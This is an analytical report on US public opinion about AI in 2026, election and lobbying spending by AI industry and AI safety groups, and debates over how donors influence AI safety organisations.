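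Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, gives people a list of issues and asks them to choose the five that the president and Congress should focus on. Before the election, AP-NORC asked people which issues were among the most important to their vote, without making them choose between issues.

| Method | Date in 2026 | AI | Cost of living | Health care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
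| Gallup: name the most important problem, with no list | September | 1% | 13% | 3% |
| Navigator Research: choose five issues from a list | Early October | 21% | 61% | 41% |
| AP-NORC: say which issues are among the most important to your vote | 8–12 October | 35% | 84% | 69% |

The AP-NORC numbers come from EconoTimes, which gives a sample of 1,119 adults. The numbers may cover only the registered voters in that sample, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives a figure for the Iran war of 62 per cent among all adults, instead of 64.

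Living costs and health care ranked above AI by every method, but the size of the gap depended on the question. For every 100 people who named the cost of living, about 8 named AI when given no list, 34 chose it from Navigator's list, and 42 called it important to their vote. A list reminds people of issues they care about but wouldn't have thought of. The question in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote made it even easier to choose AI, because it combined two issues and let voters rate several others just as highly.

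Gallup probably counted some people who fear losing their jobs to AI under unemployment. But that category also had only 1 per cent in September, so it can't include a large group of worried voters. Another 5 per cent gave miscellaneous answers, some of which may have been about AI.

Data centres may have had more effect on votes than AI itself, and voters can hold a strong view about a data centre near their home without having any view about superintelligence. In Gallup's poll of registered voters on 1–19 October, 30 per cent called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, according to EconoTimes, compared with 47 per cent for the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) places Iran among the top three issues, along with the economy and health care.

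People who work on AI risk disagree about how high the issue needs to rank. Wiblin argues that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if AI risk were the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third. Health care ranked third on Navigator's list in October, and AI would have had to nearly double its 21 per cent to match it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of AI progress, thinks AI is an important consideration but is not, and should not be, most Americans' main concern, according to 商傳媒.

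If Wiblin is right, an organisation should spend heavily on reaching ordinary voters. If a few committed officials can get a law passed while most voters think about other things, the money would do more good spent on meetings with congressional aides. The polls don't settle this, because Congress often acts on issues that few voters would name and also ignores some that many voters care about.

### How opinion and salience have changed

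Concern about AI rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT came out and then levelled off. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, compares the 37 per cent of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life in 2021 with the 50 per cent who were in September 2025. The Pew Research Center, which regularly asks the question behind both figures, found 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023 and 51 per cent in 2024. Nearly the whole increase therefore happened within eight months, when GPT-4 and the two open letters on AI risk also appeared. Pew's question can't separate the effects of these events.

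Fear of extinction, by contrast, became more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with those from three years later. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. Conservatives therefore went from being slightly more worried than liberals to being 17 points less worried.

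Many funders fear this kind of split, but AI safety organisations may have had little to do with it. Voters often take their views from politicians they like, and President Trump, who strongly supports AI and data centres, took office between the two polls. Voters in both parties also still agree on policy so far. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of Republican voters and 80 per cent of Democrats wanted stricter regulation, and in Labow's figures 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

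The share of Americans who consider AI a top issue rose later than concern about AI, and much faster. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that only 7 per cent counted it among their top five issues. That share was 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October, the biggest rise of any issue on the list that year. Opinions about AI changed much less over roughly the same period. Support for more regulation grew from 60 to 66 per cent, and a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Apparently, many people who were already uneasy about AI came to think that the government should deal with it soon.

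The number of news stories doesn't explain this rise well. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) used the Media Cloud database to count stories in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10 per cent mentioned AI throughout that period, and about 2 per cent mentioned climate change. Yet in Gallup's September poll, the environment, including climate change, had the same 1 per cent as computers and technology. The extra coverage had not made AI proportionally more pressing to the public, perhaps because many stories that mention AI are about products, share prices or school essays.

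The content of the news probably mattered more than the amount. Between August and October 2026, people heard about AI agents that misbehaved, break-ins at companies' computer systems and warnings from researchers, while an election campaign was under way. A frightening event can raise salience even if the number of stories doesn't increase. AI safety organisations campaigned during the same months, but so did their opponents, and no poll shows how much of the rise either side caused.

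MIRI, FLI and CAIS, which turned to advocacy, became much more visible in 2023, when concern was rising quickly. Salience among voters was probably very low then, since it was still only 7 per cent on Navigator's list at the end of 2025. The attention that influenced these groups must have come mainly from journalists, officials and executives. Consistent with this, MIRI cited a magazine article and a Senate forum. Groups that chose advocacy in 2023 were responding to new access to powerful people and betting that voters would care later.

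It is unknown whether people will continue to care. If October 2026 turns out to have been the peak, a fall in Navigator's measure from 21 per cent to about 10 per cent by 2031 would fit the issue-attention cycle.

### Whether extinction stories distract from other harms

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message because researchers decide at random who sees it. This makes them the best evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information, as critics of the AI safety field have long claimed. If it does, money for campaigns about extinction could make other safety work harder.

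In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether presenting AI as a catastrophic risk makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various harms.

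Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Similarly, in the autumn 2026 polls, more voters were worried about threats to jobs than about loss of control.

The experiments are strong evidence that one fear doesn't simply push out another in a reader's mind. They are weaker evidence about politics, where time and money are limited. A congressional aide with half an hour a year for AI can't spend it on both extinction and biased hiring software, and an editor with one slot for an AI story has to choose. The experiments measured what readers felt soon after seeing headlines. Studying distraction in politics would require counting hearings, bills or column inches.

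Like most tests of messages, Hoes and Gilardi's study measured concern rather than salience. Measuring only concern can mislead a campaign about whether its message worked. Suppose an organisation shows an advert to 1,000 people chosen at random and shows nothing to another 1,000. Without the advert, 66 per cent want more regulation and 21 per cent put AI among their top five issues, as in Navigator's poll. With it, those shares are 67 and 27 per cent. If the organisation asked only about regulation, it would conclude that the advert had failed. But the advert would have raised the share who put AI in their top five by six points, more than the 3.6 points or so that chance would normally produce in groups of this size.

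Even then, the organisation would have measured the advert's effect only in the hour after people saw it. It would need to ask the same people again a few weeks later, because a reminder's effect on an issue's rank can fade when the next news story comes along. The experiment also requires people to watch the whole advert, which they might not do at home.

The Seismic Foundation's research shows which subjects people already worry about. Because it is not an experiment, it can't show whether an advert about jobs makes them more likely to support a law on superintelligence. A campaign like Protect What's Human depends on that effect.

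### Whether disruptive protest helps moderates

Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations received more money after radicals became more militant, but other things also changed in those years. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested for radical flank effects in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group was radical but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

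Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as violence or property destruction. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, so people identified with them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

If the finding about radical tactics and radical demands also holds for AI, PauseAI's marches will do little to make a moderate institute look reasonable, because PauseAI makes a radical demand but mainly uses lawful protest. Blockades by Stop AI might do more. A hunger strike is hard to classify because it is an extreme tactic that harms only the striker.

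Disruptive protest can win publicity for a cause and help its moderates, but it is likely to reduce support for the radicals who take part. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on several movements, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property, because they thought the behaviour immoral and felt less connected to the protesters.

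These experiments have a serious weakness as a guide for AI safety organisations. Participants learned about both groups within a few minutes and knew which was which. Few Americans could name two AI safety organisations, and somebody who sees a blockade on the news may blame everyone who worries about AI, which would hurt the moderates as well as the radicals. The experiments also dealt with animal rights and climate change, where people have had decades to learn that a movement contains different factions.

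Evidence from a real protest is more reassuring. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Exposure to the protest was not randomly assigned, so other news that week could have contributed. Friends of the Earth had also been a household name in Britain for decades.

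None of this research measured whether officials invite a moderate AI institute to meetings or whether donors give it money, which are the outcomes that matter most to it. A funder might react to a blockade very differently from a member of the public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule against work that would inflame public discussion of AI suggests that at least some grantmakers expect confrontation to do harm.

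### Whether campaigns followed the public

AI safety organisations' campaigns in 2026 only partly followed the public's greatest concerns, which were jobs, children and data centres. FLI moved some way towards them with the adverts about skilled work and fatherhood that it launched in February 2026. MIRI's campaign did not shift, because it still wanted the same worldwide shutdown as in 2024. CAIS still worked mainly on extreme risks, but in November 2026 it organised a public attack on Anthropic. This was in line with public opinion, since 74 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but CAIS's reasons had to do with Anthropic's own conduct.

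FLI's campaign began months before the surge in salience, so it could not have been a response to it. FLI was acting on research into what people already worried about, and it may have anticipated their mood correctly. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

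FLI also reached beyond the most anxious people with its adverts about fathers and sons. Fathers were less worried than most in Navigator Research's October survey, with 29 per cent more anxious than hopeful about AI and 37 per cent more hopeful. Among mothers, 46 per cent were more anxious and 21 per cent more hopeful. Mothers would have been an easier audience, so the adverts look more like an attempt to win over undecided people, though FLI may simply have liked the story.

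By October 2026, safety may have replaced jobs as the most popular message about AI. When Navigator Research asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44 per cent chose safety and security, while the economy and effects on society each drew 35 per cent. The safety and security category combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI that threatens humanity, so the poll doesn't show how many people chose it because of extinction. But the category overlaps with what AI safety organisations have always worked on, so a group that wants to be popular has less reason to switch to other issues than it had in 2025.

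Data centres are the clearest test of whether organisations follow the public. Opposition to them is broad and intense, so an organisation that cared only about attention would have taken up the issue at once. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their local area, and that 48 per cent of all Americans were strongly opposed. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports a similar majority five months later, and 56 per cent of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll supported limits on construction.

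Yet FLI, MIRI, CAIS, PauseAI and ControlAI have not made opposition to local data centres their main demand. Their beliefs about AI explain this better than money or attention. Moving a data centre from Ohio to Texas does not make AI safer, though it may please people in Ohio. A national limit on computing power would be more relevant to extreme risks, and some organisers want to build a coalition around it. So far most of the established groups have left the issue to others, and they have fewer supporters as a result.

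Funders can push organisations towards subjects that are also popular with the public, which makes the influence of public opinion harder to identify. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, and it is developing a separate programme on the economy. If an AI safety organisation starts a project on children and chatbots in 2027, it may be responding to parents' worries or to a funder that could give $250 million a year. AI safety groups currently cannot apply to the foundation, so they have few chances to tailor proposals to it.

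### Attention that funders pay for

AI safety funders also pay for some of the public attention that appears to influence the organisations they support. Coefficient Giving's open call for projects that develop the field covers media as well as training and events, according to Manifund. FLI's Digital Media Accelerator pays online creators to make videos and other content about AI, and in September 2026 it listed the subjects it would prefer them to cover. Such a list can change what creators cover, for example when someone who made videos about gadgets switches to a listed subject, but it can also help creators who already made videos about AI safety get paid for the same work.

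The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to spend time in established newsrooms. Its funders have included Coefficient and FLI. The newsrooms decide what the fellows report, so the funders influence coverage indirectly, by increasing the number of journalists who cover AI, some of whom have had training that treats its dangers as serious. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which criticised AI safety super PACs for hiding their donors, so in at least that case money from AI safety funders paid for embarrassing reporting about their own side.

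The public can't always see these connections. Wiblin suggests three videos to send to friends who are starting to worry about AI. One is from the *New York Times*'s *The Ezra Klein Show*. Another is from the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, whose publisher gets most of its money from Coefficient, and the third is by the science channel Kurzgesagt, some of whose earlier videos Coefficient paid for. Someone who watched all three might think that three unconnected sources had reached the same conclusion, though the funding doesn't make the videos inaccurate or mean that Coefficient chose their arguments.

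Opponents of regulation seem to buy attention too. Wiblin claims that somebody is paying for networks of automated accounts on X that post in favour of the AI race and against any rules, but admits that nobody knows for sure who is responsible. Wiblin advises ordinary people to post their own views rather than respond with fake accounts, which would be dishonest and break the platforms' rules. If journalists and officials judge public opinion by what they read on X, the attention they respond to may be partly artificial.

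Paid media can create a feedback loop between funders and advocacy groups. Suppose a funder pays for videos about extinction, some viewers become worried, and a pollster records the change. An advocacy group then cites the poll in a grant application to the same funder, as evidence that the public demanded its campaign. Everyone involved may be honest, but the funder's own spending would have created part of that demand. The funder could break the loop by giving more weight to polls of people its videos had not reached.

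FLI and MIRI together spent $9.6 million on publicity and outreach in 2025, less than four cents for each American adult. That is too little to have created most of the public attention to AI or to explain why one news story in ten mentioned it. A few million dollars can still influence which of AI's dangers people hear about, especially online, where a single popular video can reach more people than a month of newspaper articles.

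FLI's Protect What's Human campaign offers a chance to measure how adverts affect salience. If salience rose faster in the five states where the campaign began than in similar states after February 2026, the adverts probably contributed. A national poll of 1,000 people is too small to test this, because the five states have about 9 per cent of the US population and would supply only about 90 respondents. FLI would need a separate poll in each state, and ideally one from before the adverts began.

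## What election and lobbying records show

Unlike polls, election filings show what AI's supporters and critics spent money on. A super PAC that buys adverts for or against a federal candidate must usually tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within two days, so the filings show which side of the AI debate bought adverts first. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The industry had played almost no part in campaign finance a few years earlier.

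### What the filings leave out

Super PACs report their donors much less often than their spending. Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.51 million on one Senate candidate. Voters had to choose without knowing who had paid for the adverts. On 1 December, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* still showed no donors, because the committee's latest income report only covered the period up to 30 September.

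Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First network's PAC for supporting Democrats, had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, according to Transformer. About $15.4 million of that (74 per cent) came from Public First Action, a non-profit that can keep its donors secret permanently because it is a 501(c)(4).

Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, which barred the use of its gift for election work. The gift could still increase election spending indirectly. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of its other income on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that instead and give the other $20 million to its super PACs, and no filing would show the change.

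The industry side also has undisclosed funding. Its main network, Leading the Future, has a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI that campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't publish its income. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

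FEC records also leave out state elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, was funding super PACs in Texas and California and planned to spend $65 million on state races. That is more than Leading the Future spent on congressional races.

### How each side raised its money

Leading the Future copied the strategy of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that strategy as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who want rules the industry opposes, and rewarding allies in both parties. The threat can work without much spending, because a politician who expects $8 million of hostile adverts may never introduce a bill.

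Fortune (2025) reported that the network launched in August 2025 with $100 million promised by backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. It spends through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

The money arrived more slowly than the announcement implied. Leading the Future's lead committee received $50.3 million in 2025, according to its report to the FEC, and another $25 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Those two sums make up nearly all of the $75.1 million that Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists for the committee, so its fundraising had almost stopped by April. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz,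 Brockman and his wife Anna supplied about 93 per cent of the whole network's $80.8 million.

In April the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The roughly $60 million unaccounted for may have gone to its non-profit, or donors may not have paid everything they pledged. Brockman, for instance, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. A spokesman for another donor, Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving.

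Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Transformer's coverage contributed to the revolt at OpenAI. AI safety funders help pay for Transformer through the Tarbell Center, so they may have indirectly helped cost the opposing side $25 million. But Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer and have a reason to emphasise its influence.

| Network | Began | Money on record |
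| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | $80.8m raised, $37.6m spent on federal races |
| Public First | Late 2025 | At least $25.9m spent on federal races |
| Guardrails Alliance | June 2026 | $11.7m raised by mid-October, including its 501(c)(4) |
| Tomorrow Together | Autumn 2026 | $4m of spending announced |

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance with backing from tech employees and unions, according to PoweredbyAI's *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026). Guardrails Alliance resembles the AI Populists more than it does the older AI safety organisations.

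*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. That is more than the $44.4 million that safety and populist committees had spent by 6 November, because Curi's total includes individual donations, such as those from AI researchers. Anthropic employees had made 302 direct donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The law limits the size of direct donations, but candidates can spend them as they like, whereas a super PAC must work separately from the candidate it supports.

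### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Including other groups' money, outside spending passed $40 million, the most for any House primary this election cycle.

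Both networks treated the race as a message to other politicians. State legislators would learn from a Bores loss that writing an AI law could end a career, or from a win that somebody would defend them if they wrote one. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that one side wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had attacked Bores and defeated him, but the new representative is not its ally and shares many of the goals of Public First, which had supported Bores.

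The attack may have helped the cause it was meant to weaken. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Axios also judged in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that industry money had made AI more visible to voters. The national effect can't have been large at first, because most of the rise in AI's salience came in September and October, months after the primary.

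Leading the Future did not mount another attack like the one on Bores. Citation Needed lists $8.2 million in spending by the group against Democrats, all or nearly all of it against Bores, and none against Republicans. Public First's $15 million may have persuaded the group that such fights were too costly, but the public's growing hostility to AI would also have discouraged them.

The network made no comparable attempt to stop Scott Wiener, the California state senator who introduced SB 1047. Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. Because only one side spent heavily, the race is weak evidence of which network's money was more persuasive.

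### The results of 3 November

After the primaries, the industry mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge calculated that 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

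| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th (Democratic primary, June) | $8.2m against Bores | About $15m for Bores | Lasher beat Bores |
| Florida 25th | $0.26m for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.86m for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5–46.4 |
| South Carolina Senate | $5.2m for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1–46.7 |
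| Montana 1st | $0.59m for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Sam Forstag (D) won |
| Nebraska Senate | None reported | $0.27m for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3–43.7 |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York and Florida, where the two networks took opposite sides. In Florida, it spent less than a third as much as Public First, supporting a sitting congressman who might have won anyway.

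Its worst defeat was in South Carolina, where Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. But most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, which suggests that party mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for their adverts. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had also found no clear case of a candidate winning or losing on AI alone.

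Super PACs' success rates are a poor guide to their power. By the summer, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries, and Bores was the only Public First candidate to have lost. A committee can get such a record by supporting people who would have won without it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to races it lost.

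### Lobbying in Washington

Safety groups spent about as much as the AI industry on congressional elections but far less on lobbying Congress. A writer who urged donors to support 501(c)(4)s claimed that the industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000.

| Who paid | Federal lobbying in 2025 | What the figure covers |
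| --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven large technology companies | Over $105m | Every subject they lobbied on |
| Clients of outside lobbying firms | Almost $92m in nine months | Work described as AI-related |
| Nvidia, which designs AI chips | $4.95m | Every subject |
| OpenAI | $2.99m | Every subject |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 | Every subject |

The $100 million includes lobbying on subjects other than AI. Meta, for example, also lobbies on tax, privacy and competition. Companies report one total each quarter and list the subjects they discussed, but not how much they spent on each. Adding the first two rows together would count some spending twice, since companies' totals include what they pay outside firms.

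The claim about the safety side is also uncertain because its source gives no figure for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies Congress. If that group spent more than $310,000 on lobbying, the Action Fund was not the biggest spender.

Even if only a tenth of the eleven companies' lobbying concerned AI, they spent about 34 times as much on it as the Action Fund spent in total. OpenAI alone spent nearly ten times as much as the Action Fund, and its lobbying budget had grown more than elevenfold since 2023.

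The industry seems to have had some influence on policy, though its spending alone doesn't show this. The Brennan Center (2025) found that much of the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 repeated arguments from industry lobbyists. The administration may have agreed with those arguments already, so the resemblance doesn't show that lobbying changed its position.

Lobbying reports also generally omit adverts that ask voters to contact Congress, so they understate the work of groups such as FLI and, on the other side, Build American AI.

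Two differences may explain why safety groups could match the industry in elections but not in lobbying. A rich donor can pay for a month of television adverts with one transfer, but a lobbying group needs experienced staff, whom AI safety organisations struggled to find. Elections also gave donors a visible opponent, which several cited as their reason for giving.

### Whether the industry's money prompted the response

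Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. Eliosoff did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money influenced the positions of most candidates. Eliosoff told Curi that if politicians fear to speak because a rich group will attack them, "that motivates me to step in".

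Michael Cohen, who gave $500,000 to a Public First super PAC, told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z [Andreessen Horowitz] PAC motivated me in particular". Public First Action's organisers also credited their fundraising to a backlash against the industry's committees, Axios reported. Donors can misremember their motives or make them sound better, but the dates support these accounts, because Leading the Future, the PAC Cohen mentions, came before all three of its rivals.

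Fear of Leading the Future's money seems to have prompted safety advocates to start spending, and public attention helped to keep them going. Leading the Future had almost stopped raising money by April 2026, yet Guardrails Alliance began in June and Tomorrow Together was spending by October. By then voters had become more worried about AI, and safety advocates saw an opening because the industry had spent less than they expected.

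Election spending did not take much money away from research. The $44.4 million that safety and populist committees spent is about 2.4 per cent of the $1.85 billion that AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Foundations can't legally pay for election adverts, so most of that money could not have gone to the committees. Some individual donors may have given less to charities as a result, but filings would not record this.

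### What the committees asked of candidates

Public First asked for less than many AI safety organisations want. Public First Action campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI development, and the Center for AI Policy wanted a licensing system. Eliosoff gave to candidates of both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. Donors told Curi that they mostly feared industry money would silence candidates, and that specific policies concerned them less.

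The average demand became more modest because new committees with broader demands joined the field. This could look like a movement becoming more moderate as it approaches power, but there is no sign that any existing group softened its position. MIRI and PauseAI did not drop their demands in order to enter elections, and charities such as MIRI can't campaign for candidates at all.

Anthropic's support suggests a different reason for the modest demands, since a company that builds advanced AI would be unlikely to fund a campaign to shut it down. Citation Needed's *Public First* calls Anthropic the network's main funder and notes that some critics think the company wants rules that would help its business. White told Michigan Public that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". However, Anthropic's $20 million was only a quarter of what Public First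 Action said it had raised by June. Without the names of the other donors, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic influenced the group's demands or already agreed with them.

Some campaigners asked candidates to take a position on campaign funding. Voters who signed *No AI money in politics*, QuitGPT's petition on Action Network, told their politicians to refuse Leading the Future's funding and condemn it publicly. A promise to refuse the money is easy to check, but a candidate can make it without supporting any particular rule on AI.

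Few of the AI groups' adverts discussed AI policy, and most concerned subjects such as health care, living costs and corruption. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI committees in Texas were running adverts that never mentioned AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns. In one advert, Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. Another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom American Mission supported, as a "MAGA warrior".

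These committees chose advert topics that the public cared about, but did not let public attention decide their goals. Voters cared more about living costs than AI, so adverts about living costs were more likely to win votes. But a candidate who wins this way has no mandate on AI. A safety group that helps to elect someone with adverts about hospitals must still persuade that person to support an AI law, and safety groups have few lobbyists to do this.

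Some politicians went further than the committees asked. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. Leading the Future, a network founded to oppose strict AI regulation, spent $200,000 to help re-elect Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, even though he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

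### Whether elections made AI safety partisan

Public First tried to avoid choosing a party. In an earlier count by Citation Needed, covering $23.3 million of its spending, $15.6 million supported Democrats and $6.5 million supported Republicans. Bores accounted for $13.2 million of the Democratic total. Across all other races, the network spent nearly three times as much on supporting Republicans as on Democrats.

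The wider movement's spending was less balanced between the parties. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Public First had spent $838,000 against Republicans in the earlier count, most of it in a Republican primary, so newer groups probably paid for most of the attacks. Thomas, who leads Guardrails Alliance, said Republican leaders and the Trump administration were on the wrong side of public opinion, and urged Democrats to take up the issue "boldly".

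Guardrails also opposed some Democrats. Other Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans who would regulate AI less. They want to protect their party's seats, but the risk is real, because a group that removes a lukewarm supporter of regulation can end up with an opponent.

People who fear partisanship point out that AI safety legislation needs Republican votes. Leading the Future has made the same argument, noting that a bill on AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate. The group benefits if its opponents lower their demands to seek a compromise, but it is right about the votes, because Democrats won control of Congress in November without the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto, and Trump remains president until January 2029.

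garrison thinks popular issues can survive partisan support. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders criticised Flock, a company that sells surveillance cameras, many right-wing users of social media agreed with the criticism while insulting Sanders. Groups on one side, garrison adds, rarely refuse money because the donor also funds the other, and companies have long given to both parties.

A conservative risks nothing by agreeing with Sanders online, while a Republican in Congress who votes for an AI law may anger the president and lose a primary. Trump's allies opened a new line of attack on Anthropic and safety advocates in September 2026, even though most Republican voters wanted stricter regulation. Popularity did not protect the movement from the party's leaders, though it may still have helped keep Republican voters on its side.

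Both camps agree that Trump's position matters most before 2029. garrison concludes that advocates should make AI a bigger public issue, with help from partisan groups that have large audiences, until ignoring it would hurt Trump more than a fall in the stock market. The cautious camp thinks Trump is more likely to sign a law if it doesn't look like a Democratic victory. Both views are compatible with funding both kinds of group, as Public First did with its separate committees for each party.

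## What investigations show about donors and wealth from AI companies

Election filings name some donors, but they don't show where the donors' fortunes came from or how those fortunes affect the groups they support. Journalists, academics and political opponents have investigated both, and they disagree about how the money influences these groups. Critics on the political right think rich donors pay AI safety organisations to exaggerate the dangers of AI. Some people within the field worry instead that money from AI companies' staff and shareholders will make the same organisations too lenient towards those companies.

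### Early inquiries and the charge of a doom industry

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would lead lawmakers to focus on speculative dangers and to favour licensing rules that could protect the biggest AI companies from competitors. The payments are easy to confirm, but their effect on policy is harder to establish because the offices chose to take the fellows and may already have cared about AI risk. A better test would compare those offices with similar ones that asked for a fellow and didn't get one.

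Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at the field more broadly in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, covering its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these sustained a single community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. This resembles anticipation, since someone who learns from a funded fellowship what counts as a good question may never think of a project that the funder would refuse. But a study of a community's habits can't show what its members would have believed with different donors. It also describes the field before AI companies' shares became a major source of wealth, so it is now mainly useful as history.

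The accusations became more political in 2025. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said a few rich donors were funding a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that in October, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. AI safety groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics.

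The critics were right that a few donors supply most of the field's money, and Weiss-Blatt's running total gave them a large number to quote. But Sacks worked for an administration that opposed most AI regulation, and Kwon's company was a target of the groups he criticised. Neither identified a group that had changed its view of AI to please a donor.

### Who spread the attacks of September 2026

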